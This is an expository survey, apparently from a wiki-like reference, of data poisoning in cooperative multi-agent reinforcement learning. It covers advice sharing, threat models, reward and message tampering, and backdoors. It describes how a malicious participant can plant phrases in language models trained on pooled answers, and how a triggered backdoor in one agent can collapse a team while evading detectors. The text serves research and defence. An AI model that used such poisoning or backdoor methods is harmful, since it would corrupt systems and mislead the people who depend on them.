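# Data poisoning in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: attacker fractions, slower convergence and threat models

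## How cooperating agents learn and what they share

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots or the programs that run them, learn by trial and error to serve a common goal. This takes a lot of experience, so agents often share part of what they have learned. In data poisoning, an attacker who controls some of the agents, or the links between them, feeds false values into this shared knowledge, and the other agents learn more slowly or learn the wrong behaviour.

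### A grid world with several robots

*BRNES* (Hossain, La and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy problem that illustrates most of this. Ten robots move left, right, up or down on a ten-by-ten grid with one goal cell, three obstacles and one bonus cell called a "freeway". A robot gains 10 points for reaching the goal and 0.5 for crossing the freeway, and loses 1.5 for bumping into an obstacle and 0.5 for bumping into the outer wall.

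In this game, the state is what a robot observes, mainly the cell it stands in. An action is one of the four moves, and a reward is the points, possibly negative, that follow a move. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An episode is one run of the game, from random starting positions until the robots finish or run out of time. The grid then resets, and the robots start again with what they have learned. The obstacles move at every step, which makes the task harder.

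An episode in *BRNES* ends when every robot has reached the goal, but in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hossain and La, 2023), a companion study on nearly the same grid world, it ends when the first robot gets there. The number of steps per episode therefore measures different things in the two papers.

### The Q-learning update

Most of the work on poisoned advice uses Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one row for each state and one column for each action, and each entry is a Q-value: an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that state. If the state were nothing but the robot's cell, a ten-by-ten grid with four moves would need 400 entries. After every move the agent corrects one of them:

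$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's state, $a$ the action it took, $r$ the reward it received and $s'$ the state it reached. The term $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest entry in the row for $s'$, which is the agent's current estimate of the best return it can get from that state. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the old estimate.

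Hossain and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.8$. Suppose a robot's entry for moving right from some cell is 2.0. It moves right, gets no reward, and lands in a cell whose best entry is 5.0. The bracketed term is $0 + 0.8 \times 5.0 = 4.0$, and the new entry is $0.9 \times 2.0 + 0.1 \times 4.0 = 2.2$.

The robot usually takes the action with the highest Q-value in its row, but with a small probability (0.08 in *BRNES*) it moves at random, in case the table is wrong. This is called ε-greedy exploration.

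The update is slow. If the table starts at zero, a robot's first step into the goal raises the entry for that move from 0 to 1.0, though its correct value is 10. The entry reaches about 6.5 after ten arrivals and takes 22 to pass 9. Value also spreads backwards from the goal only one cell at a time. The entry for the cell one step further back gains nothing from the first arrival and rises to 0.08 on the next pass, though its correct value is 8.

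Watkins and Dayan showed in 1992 that a single agent's estimates converge to the true Q-values if $\alpha$ shrinks gradually. *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) relies on this result. Learning in a team is harder, because the value of one robot's move depends on what the others do, and their behaviour is changing too. In *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021) argue that agents need guidance from an outside source to have any chance of scaling to real-world problems.

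### Why agents share

When robots share their experience, each one may need to explore less. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared independent agents with agents that shared what they sensed, the episodes they had completed, or the policies they had learned. Sharing episodes or policies sped up learning but required communication.

Later experiments gave stronger evidence that sharing helps. In *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint*, Zhu, Leung and colleagues (2020) trained four predators to surround a fleeing prey on a grid for 10,000 episodes, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Predators that shared Q-values caught the prey in significantly fewer steps than predators that learned alone. They also outperformed predators that only told each other which action to take. With the paper's proposed method, each predator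 needed to share only about 2,000 Q-values during training.

This works because the agents are interchangeable. They have the same actions and the same rewards, so a number from one table means the same thing in another, and a robot can use it without translation. (It can use a wrong number just as easily.)

Bad advice can do harm even without an attacker. In another of Zhu and colleagues' tests, two agents had to cover two landmarks on a six-by-six grid, with a tight limit on messages. Two of the sharing methods did significantly worse than no communication. The researchers suggest this is probably because learning without proper advice interferes with what the agents would have learned on their own.

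### Three ways to share

In peer-to-peer advice, an agent that is unsure about a state asks others about it, and they send back their Q-values for that state, which in the grid world means at most four numbers. The agent that asks is the advisee and the one that answers is the advisor, and any agent can play either role at any time. In Zhu and colleagues' method, the advisee overwrites its own entry with the one it receives. In Hossain and colleagues' method, it averages the answers and blends that average into its own values with a fixed weight. Either way, the advice changes the advisee's Q-table and so affects later choices, whereas a suggested action affects only one move.

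Only the advisee can check this advice, and it has little to check it against because it normally asks when it has little relevant experience. Zhu and colleagues' advisors also send a confidence score based on how often they have updated the value, but the advisee cannot verify that score. Privacy can make checking even harder. In *BRNES*, advisors use local differential privacy, randomizing their Q-values before sending them so that the advisee cannot confidently infer the true ones.

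In consensus learning, each agent regularly sends its current parameters to the agents it is linked to, without being asked, and replaces its own parameters with an average of its own and theirs. Parameters are the numbers that define an agent's estimates, either table entries or the weights of a formula or neural network that stands in for a table too big to store. Tan described an early version in which the team averages complete Q-tables at fixed intervals.

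*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Yi, Li and colleagues, considers a partially connected network, where each agent interacts only with nearby ones. Averaging takes longer to spread a value across such a network. Suppose three robots in a row hold 0, 0 and 9 for the same entry, and each averages with its immediate neighbours. After one round they hold 0, 3 and 4.5, and after a second 1.5, 2.5 and 3.75. The first robot's value now partly reflects the third robot's experience, although the two have no direct link. The first robot can compare its neighbour's number with its own, but it cannot tell where that number came from or whether the neighbour sent the same number to everyone else.

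In federated reinforcement learning, each agent learns from its own experience, keeps that experience private, and sends a central server only an update, such as a change to its table or a gradient (the direction and size of a proposed change to its parameters). The server combines the updates and sends the result back to all agents. *Federated Q-learning* uses event-triggered synchronization to reduce the number of messages. The server can compare all the updates, which no peer in the other two arrangements can do, but it cannot see the experience behind them, and the agents have to trust the server. Hossain and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier centralized method by Matta and colleagues, in which an aggregator collects the extreme Q-values from all agents. They say the method learns fast but makes the aggregator a single point of failure.

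### Who asks and who answers

Agents that advise each other need rules about when to give advice. In *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), Torrey and Taylor had one fully trained teacher watch one student and suggest actions a fixed number of times. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), Amir, Kamar and colleagues let the student and teacher jointly initiate exchanges, so the teacher did not have to watch all the time.

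*Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017) then removed the need for an expert teacher. Agents advise each other even though all of them may still be learning, because at any moment different agents have explored different parts of the problem. The difficulty is knowing whose advice is worth following. Torrey and Taylor's teacher gave advice in states where its best and worst Q-values were far apart. That gap is a sensible sign of a state's importance once the Q-table is fully learned, but in a half-learned table it is mostly noise. When da Silva and colleagues tried the rule on three robot-soccer players learning from scratch, the players did significantly worse between roughly episodes 100 and 750 than players without advice.

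Da Silva and colleagues instead counted how often an agent had visited each state. An agent that has been in a state many times probably has better Q-values for it, so it should ask for advice less and give it more. They called this a coarse estimate, but from episode 1,400 to the end of training, the better of their two methods, which also takes the gap between Q-values into account, beat learning without advice. It used less than 40% of its advice budget.

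Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact version of the rules. Advisee $i$ asks, and advisor $j$ answers, with probabilities

$$P_{ask} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\sqrt{\frac{C_i'}{C_i}}, \qquad P_{give} = \left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_j}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C_j'}{C_j}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the agent has visited the state, $C$ is the communication budget it started with and $C'$ is what remains. A robot that has been in a cell 100 times and has its whole budget left asks with probability 0.1, and with a quarter of the budget left it asks with probability 0.05. An advisor with 400 visits and a full budget answers 95% of the time. Two cut-offs apply as well. The advisee does not ask before a minimum number of visits, so that it cannot burn through its budget in the first few episodes, and an advisor with fewer visits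 than the advisee stays silent.

Ye and colleagues count questions and answers against one budget, reasoning that a wireless sensor has one battery. Hossain and colleagues use separate budgets of 100,000 requests and 10,000 answers, and let an agent ask only about states it has visited between 100 and 100,000 times. Their published algorithm has an agent ask whenever its asking probability is above zero and below 0.1, rather than drawing a random number against that probability. The probability is always below 0.1 after 100 visits, so with these settings an agent asks, and can receive false advice, every time it enters such a state until it uses up its request budget or reaches the upper limit on visits.

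The protocol's limits on the advisee restrict an attacker, because an advisee that does not ask takes in no advice. The advisor, however, enforces its own limits, so a dishonest one can ignore its visit count and budget and answer every request, unless the advisee keeps a separate tally. The basic protocol also does not teach the advisee whom to avoid, although some later work tries to. *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that learn to ignore bad advice.

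### Poisoning and test-time attacks

Poisoning means corrupting what agents learn from while they are still in training. Reinforcement learning is vulnerable throughout training because the agent gathers its examples as it goes. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of security and privacy, points out that an attacker can make small changes to the states, the rewards or the information about the environment at any stage. Cooperating agents can also be poisoned through the messages they learn from. Some papers, including *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), use the term "training-time attacks" for poisoning.

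A test-time attack disturbs agents that have already finished learning. Suppose an attacker tampers with a trained robot's sensor so that an obstacle looks like an empty cell. The robot hits the obstacle, but its Q-table is as good as before, and once the sensor works again so does the robot. Now suppose that during training an advisor convinces the robot that moving towards the obstacle is worth 9 points. That number sits in the table after the advisor has gone, and the robot acts on it until enough collisions have worn it down. (If a robot goes on learning after its owner puts it to work, false values fed to it then are still poisoning. The test is whether they enter the learning.)

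A Byzantine agent is a participant that may send anything, including different messages to different neighbours. The name comes from a problem posed by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some may be traitors.

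## What a poisoning attacker controls, knows and wants

The word "Byzantine" describes what an agent may send, but not how many agents the attacker has taken over or what the attacker wants. A threat model fills these gaps by specifying what the attacker can alter, what they know, what they want, and what limits them.

On the ten-robot grid, one attacker might control a single robot and never see another robot's Q-table. It might want to delay the team in finding the goal, while having to keep its false Q-values believable. Another attacker might be able to edit every robot's record of its rewards. A rule that ignores one odd advisor could stop the first attacker but would do nothing about the second.

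Researchers usually classify an attacker's knowledge as white-box or black-box. A white-box attacker knows the learning algorithm and can read the parameters of the victim's policy, while a black-box attacker cannot see the policy's design or parameters. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that attacks that need less information apply to more systems but are harder to design and typically less effective. But the labels vary between papers. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a "gray-box" attacker knows which policy they want the victims to adopt but nothing about the environment or the algorithm, and a black-box attacker does not know the target policy either.

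Limits on the attacker are harder to compare because papers measure them differently. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies test-time attacks, limits the number of compromised agents and how much the attacker may change what each of them observes. Poisoning studies also limit the number of links altered per round, the total change to recorded rewards, or how far a compromised agent's behaviour departs from normal. These measures can't be converted into one another, so a limit that is small in one paper may be large by another paper's measure.

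### Messages, links and rewards

The most direct attack is to join the team and share false knowledge. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tests this on a group of language models. Several computers each train a model on maths or coding problems. Each computer writes several answers, a fixed rule scores them right or wrong, and all the computers learn from the pooled answers, so the shared knowledge is recorded experience. In the main experiments, one computer in four was malicious and supplied a quarter of the answers. Its answers earned full marks but contained extra content planted by the attacker.

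This works because of how the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, hands out credit. Each answer gets a single score, called its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all answers to the same problem. Suppose six of the 12 answers to a problem are right, including the attacker's three. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer scores +1. The update then makes every word of those answers more likely, including the words the attacker planted.

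After about 40 training iterations, almost all of the honest models' answers contained a planted phrase. The rate for a planted arithmetic error (2 + 2 = 5) levelled off at around 90%, and the rate for a planted import of the attacker's software library passed 50%. The attacker started with worked solutions to the problems. When Blagoev and colleagues repeated two of the attacks without these solutions, the attacker guessed the right answers by majority vote among several attempts, and the attacks still worked.

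An attacker can also tamper with the messages between agents without compromising any of the agents. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, define a Byzantine edge attack as one that arbitrarily alters or drops messages in transit while all the agents follow the protocol. The attacker can tamper with up to $F$ links per round of communication and can switch links between rounds. Tampering with a link can corrupt what the agents at both ends receive, so the attacker affects at most $2F$ agents per round. With $F = 1$ and suitable links, an attacker on the ten-robot grid could corrupt what two robots receive in one round and what all ten receive within five. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) considers a more limited attacker, who alters only the messages that one agent receives, and works out which messages to alter, and when, to do the most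 damage.

When an attacker tampers with a link, the sender's true value still exists, and the receiver may be able to get it by another route. Lee and Panagou's defence relies on this. If the sender is lying, there may be no accurate copy of its experience anywhere.

An attacker can also poison rewards. In *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agents learn from a fixed dataset, and an outsider edits the rewards before the agents see the data. The attacker wants each agent to adopt a chosen policy and wants to change the rewards as little as possible. Considering the agents together can reduce the changes needed. Suppose two agents each choose action 1 or action 2. If both choose 1, each receives 3, and if both choose 2, each receives 0. If they differ, the one that chose 1 receives 1 and the other receives 2. Action 1 is one point better whatever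 the other agent does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), so an attacker who wants both agents to choose it doesn't need to change the data. An attacker who considered each agent separately would see rewards of 3 or 1 for action 1 and 2 or 0 for action 2. Because these ranges overlap, this attacker would alter both agents' rewards unnecessarily.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2025), the attacker adds a false reward to the simulated environment. Up to ten four-legged robots learn to walk towards a target. They earn at most 1 per step for walking well, plus 1 for touching the target. The attacker adds a cube that gives every robot a reward of 100 whenever any one of them touches it, as much as 100 steps of perfect walking. The others are therefore rewarded for whatever they were doing at the time. Choi and colleagues report that the robots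 stop walking properly and rush towards the cube.

This study is a very preliminary, late-breaking conference report. Its project page has an empty results table and placeholder figures, with a note that the numbers are pending the original run logs. On a second page about the same report, Choi and colleagues instead describe taxi fleets and an attacker who corrupts a fraction of the reward observations. That page has no measurements either. A reward of 100 would plausibly swamp a reward of 1, but it is still unknown how much this harms a team and whether larger teams suffer more.

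Attackers can also tamper with actions, so that an agent does something other than what it chose. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that in some games, no attack of a standard type can be both efficient and successful if it changes only actions or only rewards, even when the attacker has full knowledge.

### Poisoning by behaviour

An attacker can poison a learner by controlling another agent in its environment, without sending the learner a message or directly editing its rewards. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* considers a victim that learns while acting alongside a peer. The victim's rewards and next state depend on both agents' actions, so an attacker who controls the peer during training partly controls what the victim experiences. The attacker wants the victim to adopt a particular policy, called the target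 policy, while the peer departs as little as possible from its default behaviour. The attacker needs no access to the victim's training, provided the victim learns a nearly best response to whatever the peer does.

Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues give a one-move example. The peer can play $a$ or $b$, and the victim can play $a$, $b$ or nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, $r$ (between 0 and 1) for doing nothing, and 0 otherwise. By default the peer always plays $a$, so the victim should play $a$ too. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing, and wants that choice to be better than the alternatives by a margin $\epsilon$.

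Let $p$ be the probability that the peer plays $a$. Then playing $a$ earns the victim $p$ on average, and playing $b$ earns $1-p$. The attack needs

$$r \ge \max(p,\,1-p) + \epsilon$$

The larger of $p$ and $1-p$ is always at least 0.5, so the attack is possible only if $r \ge 0.5 + \epsilon$. If $r = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the peer has to play $b$ between 40% and 60% of the time, and 40% keeps it closest to its default. If $r = 0.4$, the attack fails whatever the peer does. An attacker who could edit rewards would not face this limit, because they could raise $r$ to $1 + \epsilon$ without changing the peer's behaviour.

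Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether the attack can work is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P equals NP. The problem is hard because the peer's policy affects both what the peer does in each state and how often the pair visits that state. It becomes tractable if the peer's actions do not affect which state comes next. Reward poisoning, by contrast, can always force the target policy if the attacker may change the rewards by any amount, but it can also fail if rewards are capped.

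Two simulations show the same limits. In one, the agents move left or right through nine states. By default the peer always goes left, and the attacker wants the victim always to go right. In the other, the victim buys stock for a warehouse and the attacker sets the demand. In both, the target policy became harder to force as the attacker's influence over the peer fell, and at some settings the search found no solution. The target policy was also harder to force on victims that learned less exactly, because it then had to beat the alternatives by a wider margin.

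The victim in this work learns alone and takes no advice, so there are no messages for a defence to inspect. The attacker can only make the peer take actions that are available to a peer.

### Delay, a chosen policy or a hidden trigger

An attacker who only wants to slow learning does not need to aim for a particular wrong policy. It is enough to make useful experience rarer or false values slower to correct, and the team may still learn the task eventually. *Model and Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on the learning process that tamper with how agents sample actions during training, but so slightly that the other agents cannot tell the tampering from exploration. In the *BRNES* grid world, for example, a robot makes about one move in 12 at random, so an attacker who chose some of those moves would leave the number of odd moves unchanged. *Model and Method* reports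 that its attacks significantly undermine the learning algorithms by upsetting the balance between exploring and using what the agents already know.

An attacker who wants the agents to adopt a particular policy succeeds when they adopt it, however fast they learn. Performance figures may not show this at all. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiment, the honest models could get full marks on a maths problem and still output the planted phrase, because the marking rule checked only the format and the final answer.

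A backdoor is even harder to notice, because the compromised agent behaves normally until it observes a trigger, a signal that the attacker chose in advance. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor in one agent and measured the effect on the whole team. Their attacker is either a user of the system or runs a training service that the victims have hired. In both cases, the attacker retrains one agent that has already learned the task and leaves its teammates unchanged.

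Most of the tests used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a combat game in which a team of learning agents fights enemy units. The teams have eight agents on the 8m map, three on 3m and five on 2s3z. Fang and colleagues attacked three common algorithms. VDN and QMIX learn a Q-value for the whole team by combining the agents' individual Q-values, and MAPPO trains a policy for each agent using a central evaluator. The table shows how often the team won.

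| Map (team size) | Algorithm | No backdoor | Backdoor, not triggered | Backdoor, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m (8) | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| 8m (8) | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8m (8) | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 3m (3) | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 3m (3) | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3m (3) | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 2s3z (5) | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
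| 2s3z (5) | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 2s3z (5) | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

Losing one good fighter out of eight would not normally take a team from 95.6% to 3.1%. In the recorded games, the compromised agent left the battle but stayed within sight of its teammates. Some of them moved into bad positions, and the team stopped concentrating its fire. In Pursuit, where eight agents try to surround ten evaders, the triggered team took longer to catch them all.

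Without the trigger, win rates fell by only about two to seven percentage points, which an owner could easily put down to an imperfect training run. Two detection methods that look for unusual patterns inside the network could not separate triggered from normal samples in the VDN model tested. A third, BIRD, which looks for sudden drops in reward, caught the backdoor in two of the nine combinations of map and algorithm. According to Fang and colleagues, existing detectors struggle because they look for the trigger and the bad behaviour together, whereas this backdoor's bad behaviour starts after the trigger has passed.

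Fang and colleagues contrast their attack with MARNet, an earlier attack that puts a backdoor in every agent, and with One4All, which also compromises a single agent but uses distance as the trigger. *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* reverses the arrangement in *BLAST* by putting the backdoors in the teammates and having one adversary agent trigger them with a few actions.

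### Can the victims adapt?

Wu and colleagues argue that test-time attacks may exaggerate the harm, because the agents did not anticipate an attacker and cannot learn from the experience. They therefore attack during training, when the agents observe the poisoned experience and can adapt to it.

The objection applies to *BLAST*, even though its backdoor comes from poisoning. The attacker poisons the training of one agent. The others keep their existing policies, so for them the triggered game is a test-time attack. The 3.1% win rate was measured while those policies were fixed. If the other agents had kept learning alongside the compromised one, they might have learned not to follow it.

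Adapting does not always protect a model, however, because poison can also enter through learning. Blagoev and colleagues' honest models picked up the planted phrase by learning from the pool. Whether adapting helps seems to depend on whether the feedback is honest. In one of their defences, a second language model judged each answer and cancelled the reward for any it found malicious. The honest models still picked up the arithmetic error, but they unlearned it after about iteration 50.

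Andam and colleagues defend studying test-time attacks because interfering with training is not always feasible and systems are arguably more vulnerable once deployed. They and Wu and colleagues can both be right, since this argument is about opportunity and Wu and colleagues' is about damage. A win rate from a test-time attack is therefore poor evidence of what poisoning would do to a team that is still learning.

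### Faults, honest outliers and agents that do not train

Suppose a robot's position sensor breaks during training, so the robot records rewards against the wrong cells and shares the resulting Q-values. Its teammates learn from false values just as they would under attack. *Personalized and Resilient Distributed Learning Through Opinion Dynamics* (2025) notes that agents with many outliers in their data can degrade shared training even without an attacker, and calls for resilient methods to handle both cases. Lee and Panagou likewise use "Byzantine" for faults as well as attacks. But a broken sensor is a fault rather than poisoning, because nobody chooses the errors or their timing, and there is no attacker whose knowledge or goals can be described. It would be poisoning if someone deliberately fed the sensor a false position signal during training, even though the robot's records might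 look identical. A defence built for the worst case should handle both, but surviving a broken sensor is weak evidence that a team would survive an attacker, who can target the most damaging cells.

An honest agent with unusual rewards can be hard to tell from an attacker. *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning* (Xie, Mou and Sundaram, 2021) studies a network in which each agent has private costs and the team tries to minimize the average. Suppose nine agents find that an action costs 2 and the tenth reports 12. If the tenth is honest, the true average is 3 and the team should count its report. If it is lying, the honest agents' average is 2 and the team should ignore the report. The other agents can't tell which is the case because they can't see the tenth agent's costs. Xie and colleagues therefore conclude that learning the true team optimum is generally impossible with adversaries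 present, and settle for approximating the optimum of the honest agents.

An accurate report is not poisoning, however strange it looks, but the receiver can see only how strange it looks. Blagoev and colleagues say they don't filter out answers with unusual rewards for this reason, because a model early in training needs its few unusually good answers to improve.

The last case involves agents that do not train at all. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, put three cooperative language-model agents and one malicious one on a line of 21 positions. The cooperative agents had ten rounds of messages and moves to gather at the same position. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the policy that chose the malicious agent's moves, rewarding it for every round of disagreement. Across ten mixes of stubborn, suggestible and neutral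 agents, the share of runs that ended in agreement fell from 95% to 83%, and the average run lengthened from 4.32 to 4.91 rounds. The results are preliminary and uneven. With two stubborn agents and one neutral one, agreement rose from 82% to 96%.

Slow agreement is also an unreliable sign of an attacker. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of language-model agents tried to settle on a number, and only 41.6% of 600 runs without an attacker ended in valid agreement. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might exist cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. With malicious agents actually present, the groups mostly ran out of time and seldom agreed on a wrong value. In classical theory, a suitable algorithm can bring $N$ fully connected agents to agreement despite $B$ misbehaving ones if $N \ge 3B+1$, so ten agents could tolerate three.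 *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that prompted language models can fail even when the share of misbehaving agents is well below that limit.

The insider in Sun and colleagues' experiment carries out a test-time attack, because only the insider learned. The other agents read its messages, but their parameters stayed the same. The four questions still apply to the insider, which has an aim, a point of entry and a limit of ten rounds. It delays the group, which a poisoning attacker may also want to do. If the other agents' owner later trained them on transcripts of those discussions, the same messages would become poisoned training data.

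## Localized and global attacks

Researchers mean different things when they call an attack "localized" or "local". In Hossain and La's grid world, a robot asks for advice only within a zone around itself, so a dishonest advisor can mislead only the robots nearby. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) uses "local" for an attacker who tampers with what a few agents observe in their own environments, even though a server then spreads the damage to all agents. In *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who falsifies the rewards that one agent observes also affects the whole group.

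Hossain and La's label refers to who receives the false values, while the other two refer to where the attacker gets in. It helps to separate access, the part of the system the attacker can alter, from reach, the part that is harmed. A localized attack has access to only some agents, links or neighbourhoods, however far the harm spreads. A global attack has access to every agent's data or feedback, or to a central point on which all the agents depend.

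| | Narrow reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Localized access** | A dishonest advisor misleads the few robots in its zone | An attacker falsifies one agent's rewards, and a team that pools its rewards settles on the wrong option |
| **Global access** | An attacker who can edit every robot's feedback uses it to lower one robot's rewards | An attacker edits every agent's rewards in a dataset, and all of them learn the attacker's policy |

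The number of compromised participants does not determine whether an attack is localized or global. Taking over a federated server is a global attack even though the server is one machine. The classification also does not depend on what the attacker can observe, and some attackers who can alter only one agent's rewards need to observe all the other agents.

### An attacker between the agents and the environment

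In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai give the attacker about as much access as possible. The attacker sits between the agents and the environment and sees every state, action and reward. The attacker can replace an agent's action before it reaches the environment and change a reward before it reaches the agent. The attacker wants the agents to follow a target policy, and the agents do not know the attacker is there.

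Liu and Lai evaluate attacks using two totals. The attack cost increases by one for each action the attacker changes, and by the size of the change for each reward. The attack loss counts how often an agent chooses an action other than the target. They call an attack efficient and successful if both totals are $o(T)$, meaning they grow more slowly than the number of training steps $T$.

Suppose the cost is $10\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 steps it is 1,000, or 0.1 per step, and after a million steps it is 10,000, or 0.01 per step. The attacker interferes less and less, and the agents go on obeying anyway. An attacker who had to spend 0.1 on every step would have spent 100,000 by then. (A slowly growing cost is not necessarily a small one. A team that trains for only 10,000 steps might see heavy interference throughout.)

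To keep the cost down, the attacker has to leave the agents alone once they obey. This is why changing only actions, or only rewards, can fail. Take a game with one move, in which both agents always receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The attacker wants both agents to defect, which gives the lowest reward, 0.1. An attacker who can change only actions can punish disobedience only by substituting another pair of actions, and no pair gives a reward below 0.1. The attacker must therefore raise the average reward for obedience above 0.1, for example to 0.19 by changing "both defect" to "both cooperate" one time in ten throughout training. The number of changed actions then grows in proportion to $T$.

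Changing only rewards would work in this game. The attacker could pay 0.1 to any agent that defects and 0 to any that cooperates, and would never need to touch the rewards of two agents that both defect. It stops working when actions also determine what happens next. In Liu and Lai's second example, two agents that defect on the first move go to a poor state with probability 0.9 and a rich state with probability 0.1. If either cooperates, the probabilities are reversed. On the second move, defecting together pays 0.1 in the poor state and 0.9 in the rich one. The attacker wants the agents to defect throughout. On average, each agent gets

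$$\text{obeying: } 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.38$$

$$\text{disobeying on the first move: } r + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = r + 0.82$$

where 0.2 is the reward for defecting together on the first move and $r$ is whatever the attacker lets a disobedient agent have. Rewards in this game lie between 0 and 1. Even with $r = 0$, disobedience pays more than twice as much. The attacker could raise the 0.2 or cut the 0.9, but the agents collect both of those while obeying, so the attacker would have to keep paying. Without the limits on rewards, a large enough fine for disobedience would always work, but Liu and Lai point out that a reward outside the normal range is easy to detect.

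An attacker can solve this problem by changing both actions and rewards. When an agent chooses an action other than the target, the attacker replaces it with the target action and sets that agent's reward to zero. Otherwise, the attacker changes nothing. In the two-move game, an agent can no longer reach the rich state more often by disobeying, because the environment receives only the target action. Disobeying on the first move now earns 0.18, compared with 0.38 for obeying. Even a gray-box attacker, who knows only the target policy, can do this, provided every target action has a positive reward.

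For $m$ agents, the expected cost of this mixed attack is at most

$$\frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the smallest average reward for a target action. $\mathcal{R}(T)$ is a ceiling on each agent's regret, meaning the reward it loses over training compared with the best policy in hindsight. With two agents and $R_{\min} = 0.1$, the ceiling on the cost is 40 times the ceiling on regret. Better learners have lower regret, so the guarantee is strongest against the best learners. They soon stop trying actions that don't pay, and the attacker decides which ones don't pay.

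In simulations of the two-move game over ten million episodes, only the mixed attack's cost and loss grew more slowly than $T$. Liu and Lai then changed the target policy to one in which the agents cooperate on the first move and in the poor state, and defect only in the rich state. With this target, all three attacks worked. Whether partial access is enough therefore depends on both the game and the attacker's target policy.

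An attacker with a goal but no target policy must first find a policy by taking over every agent's actions for a while. If this phase lasts $K^{2/3}$ of $K$ episodes, or about 46,000 out of ten million, the attack's cost and loss also grow no faster than $K^{2/3}$. Liu and Lai tested this on three robots that collect cans. In one test the attacker wanted to maximize the first robot's rewards, and in another to minimize the rewards of the other two. In both tests the attacker had access to all three robots but did not aim to harm all of them.

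### Poisoned datasets

*Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also gives the attacker access to every agent's rewards, but only once, in a recorded dataset. The attacker tries to make the target policy dominant, meaning each agent's target action is best whatever the others do. Any agent that avoids clearly inferior actions will then follow the policy, so the attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the agents use.

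The earlier example of two agents choosing between actions 1 and 2 has these rewards, with agent 1's first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Playing 1 is already dominant, so only an attacker who considers each agent separately would change the data to get both agents to play 1. How much that attacker changes depends on the data. Suppose that in a dataset of ten plays, both agents played 1 once, both played 2 once, and each mixed pair of actions occurred four times. Agent 1 then averaged 1.4 from action 1 (3 once and 1 four times) and 1.6 from action 2 (2 four times and 0 once).

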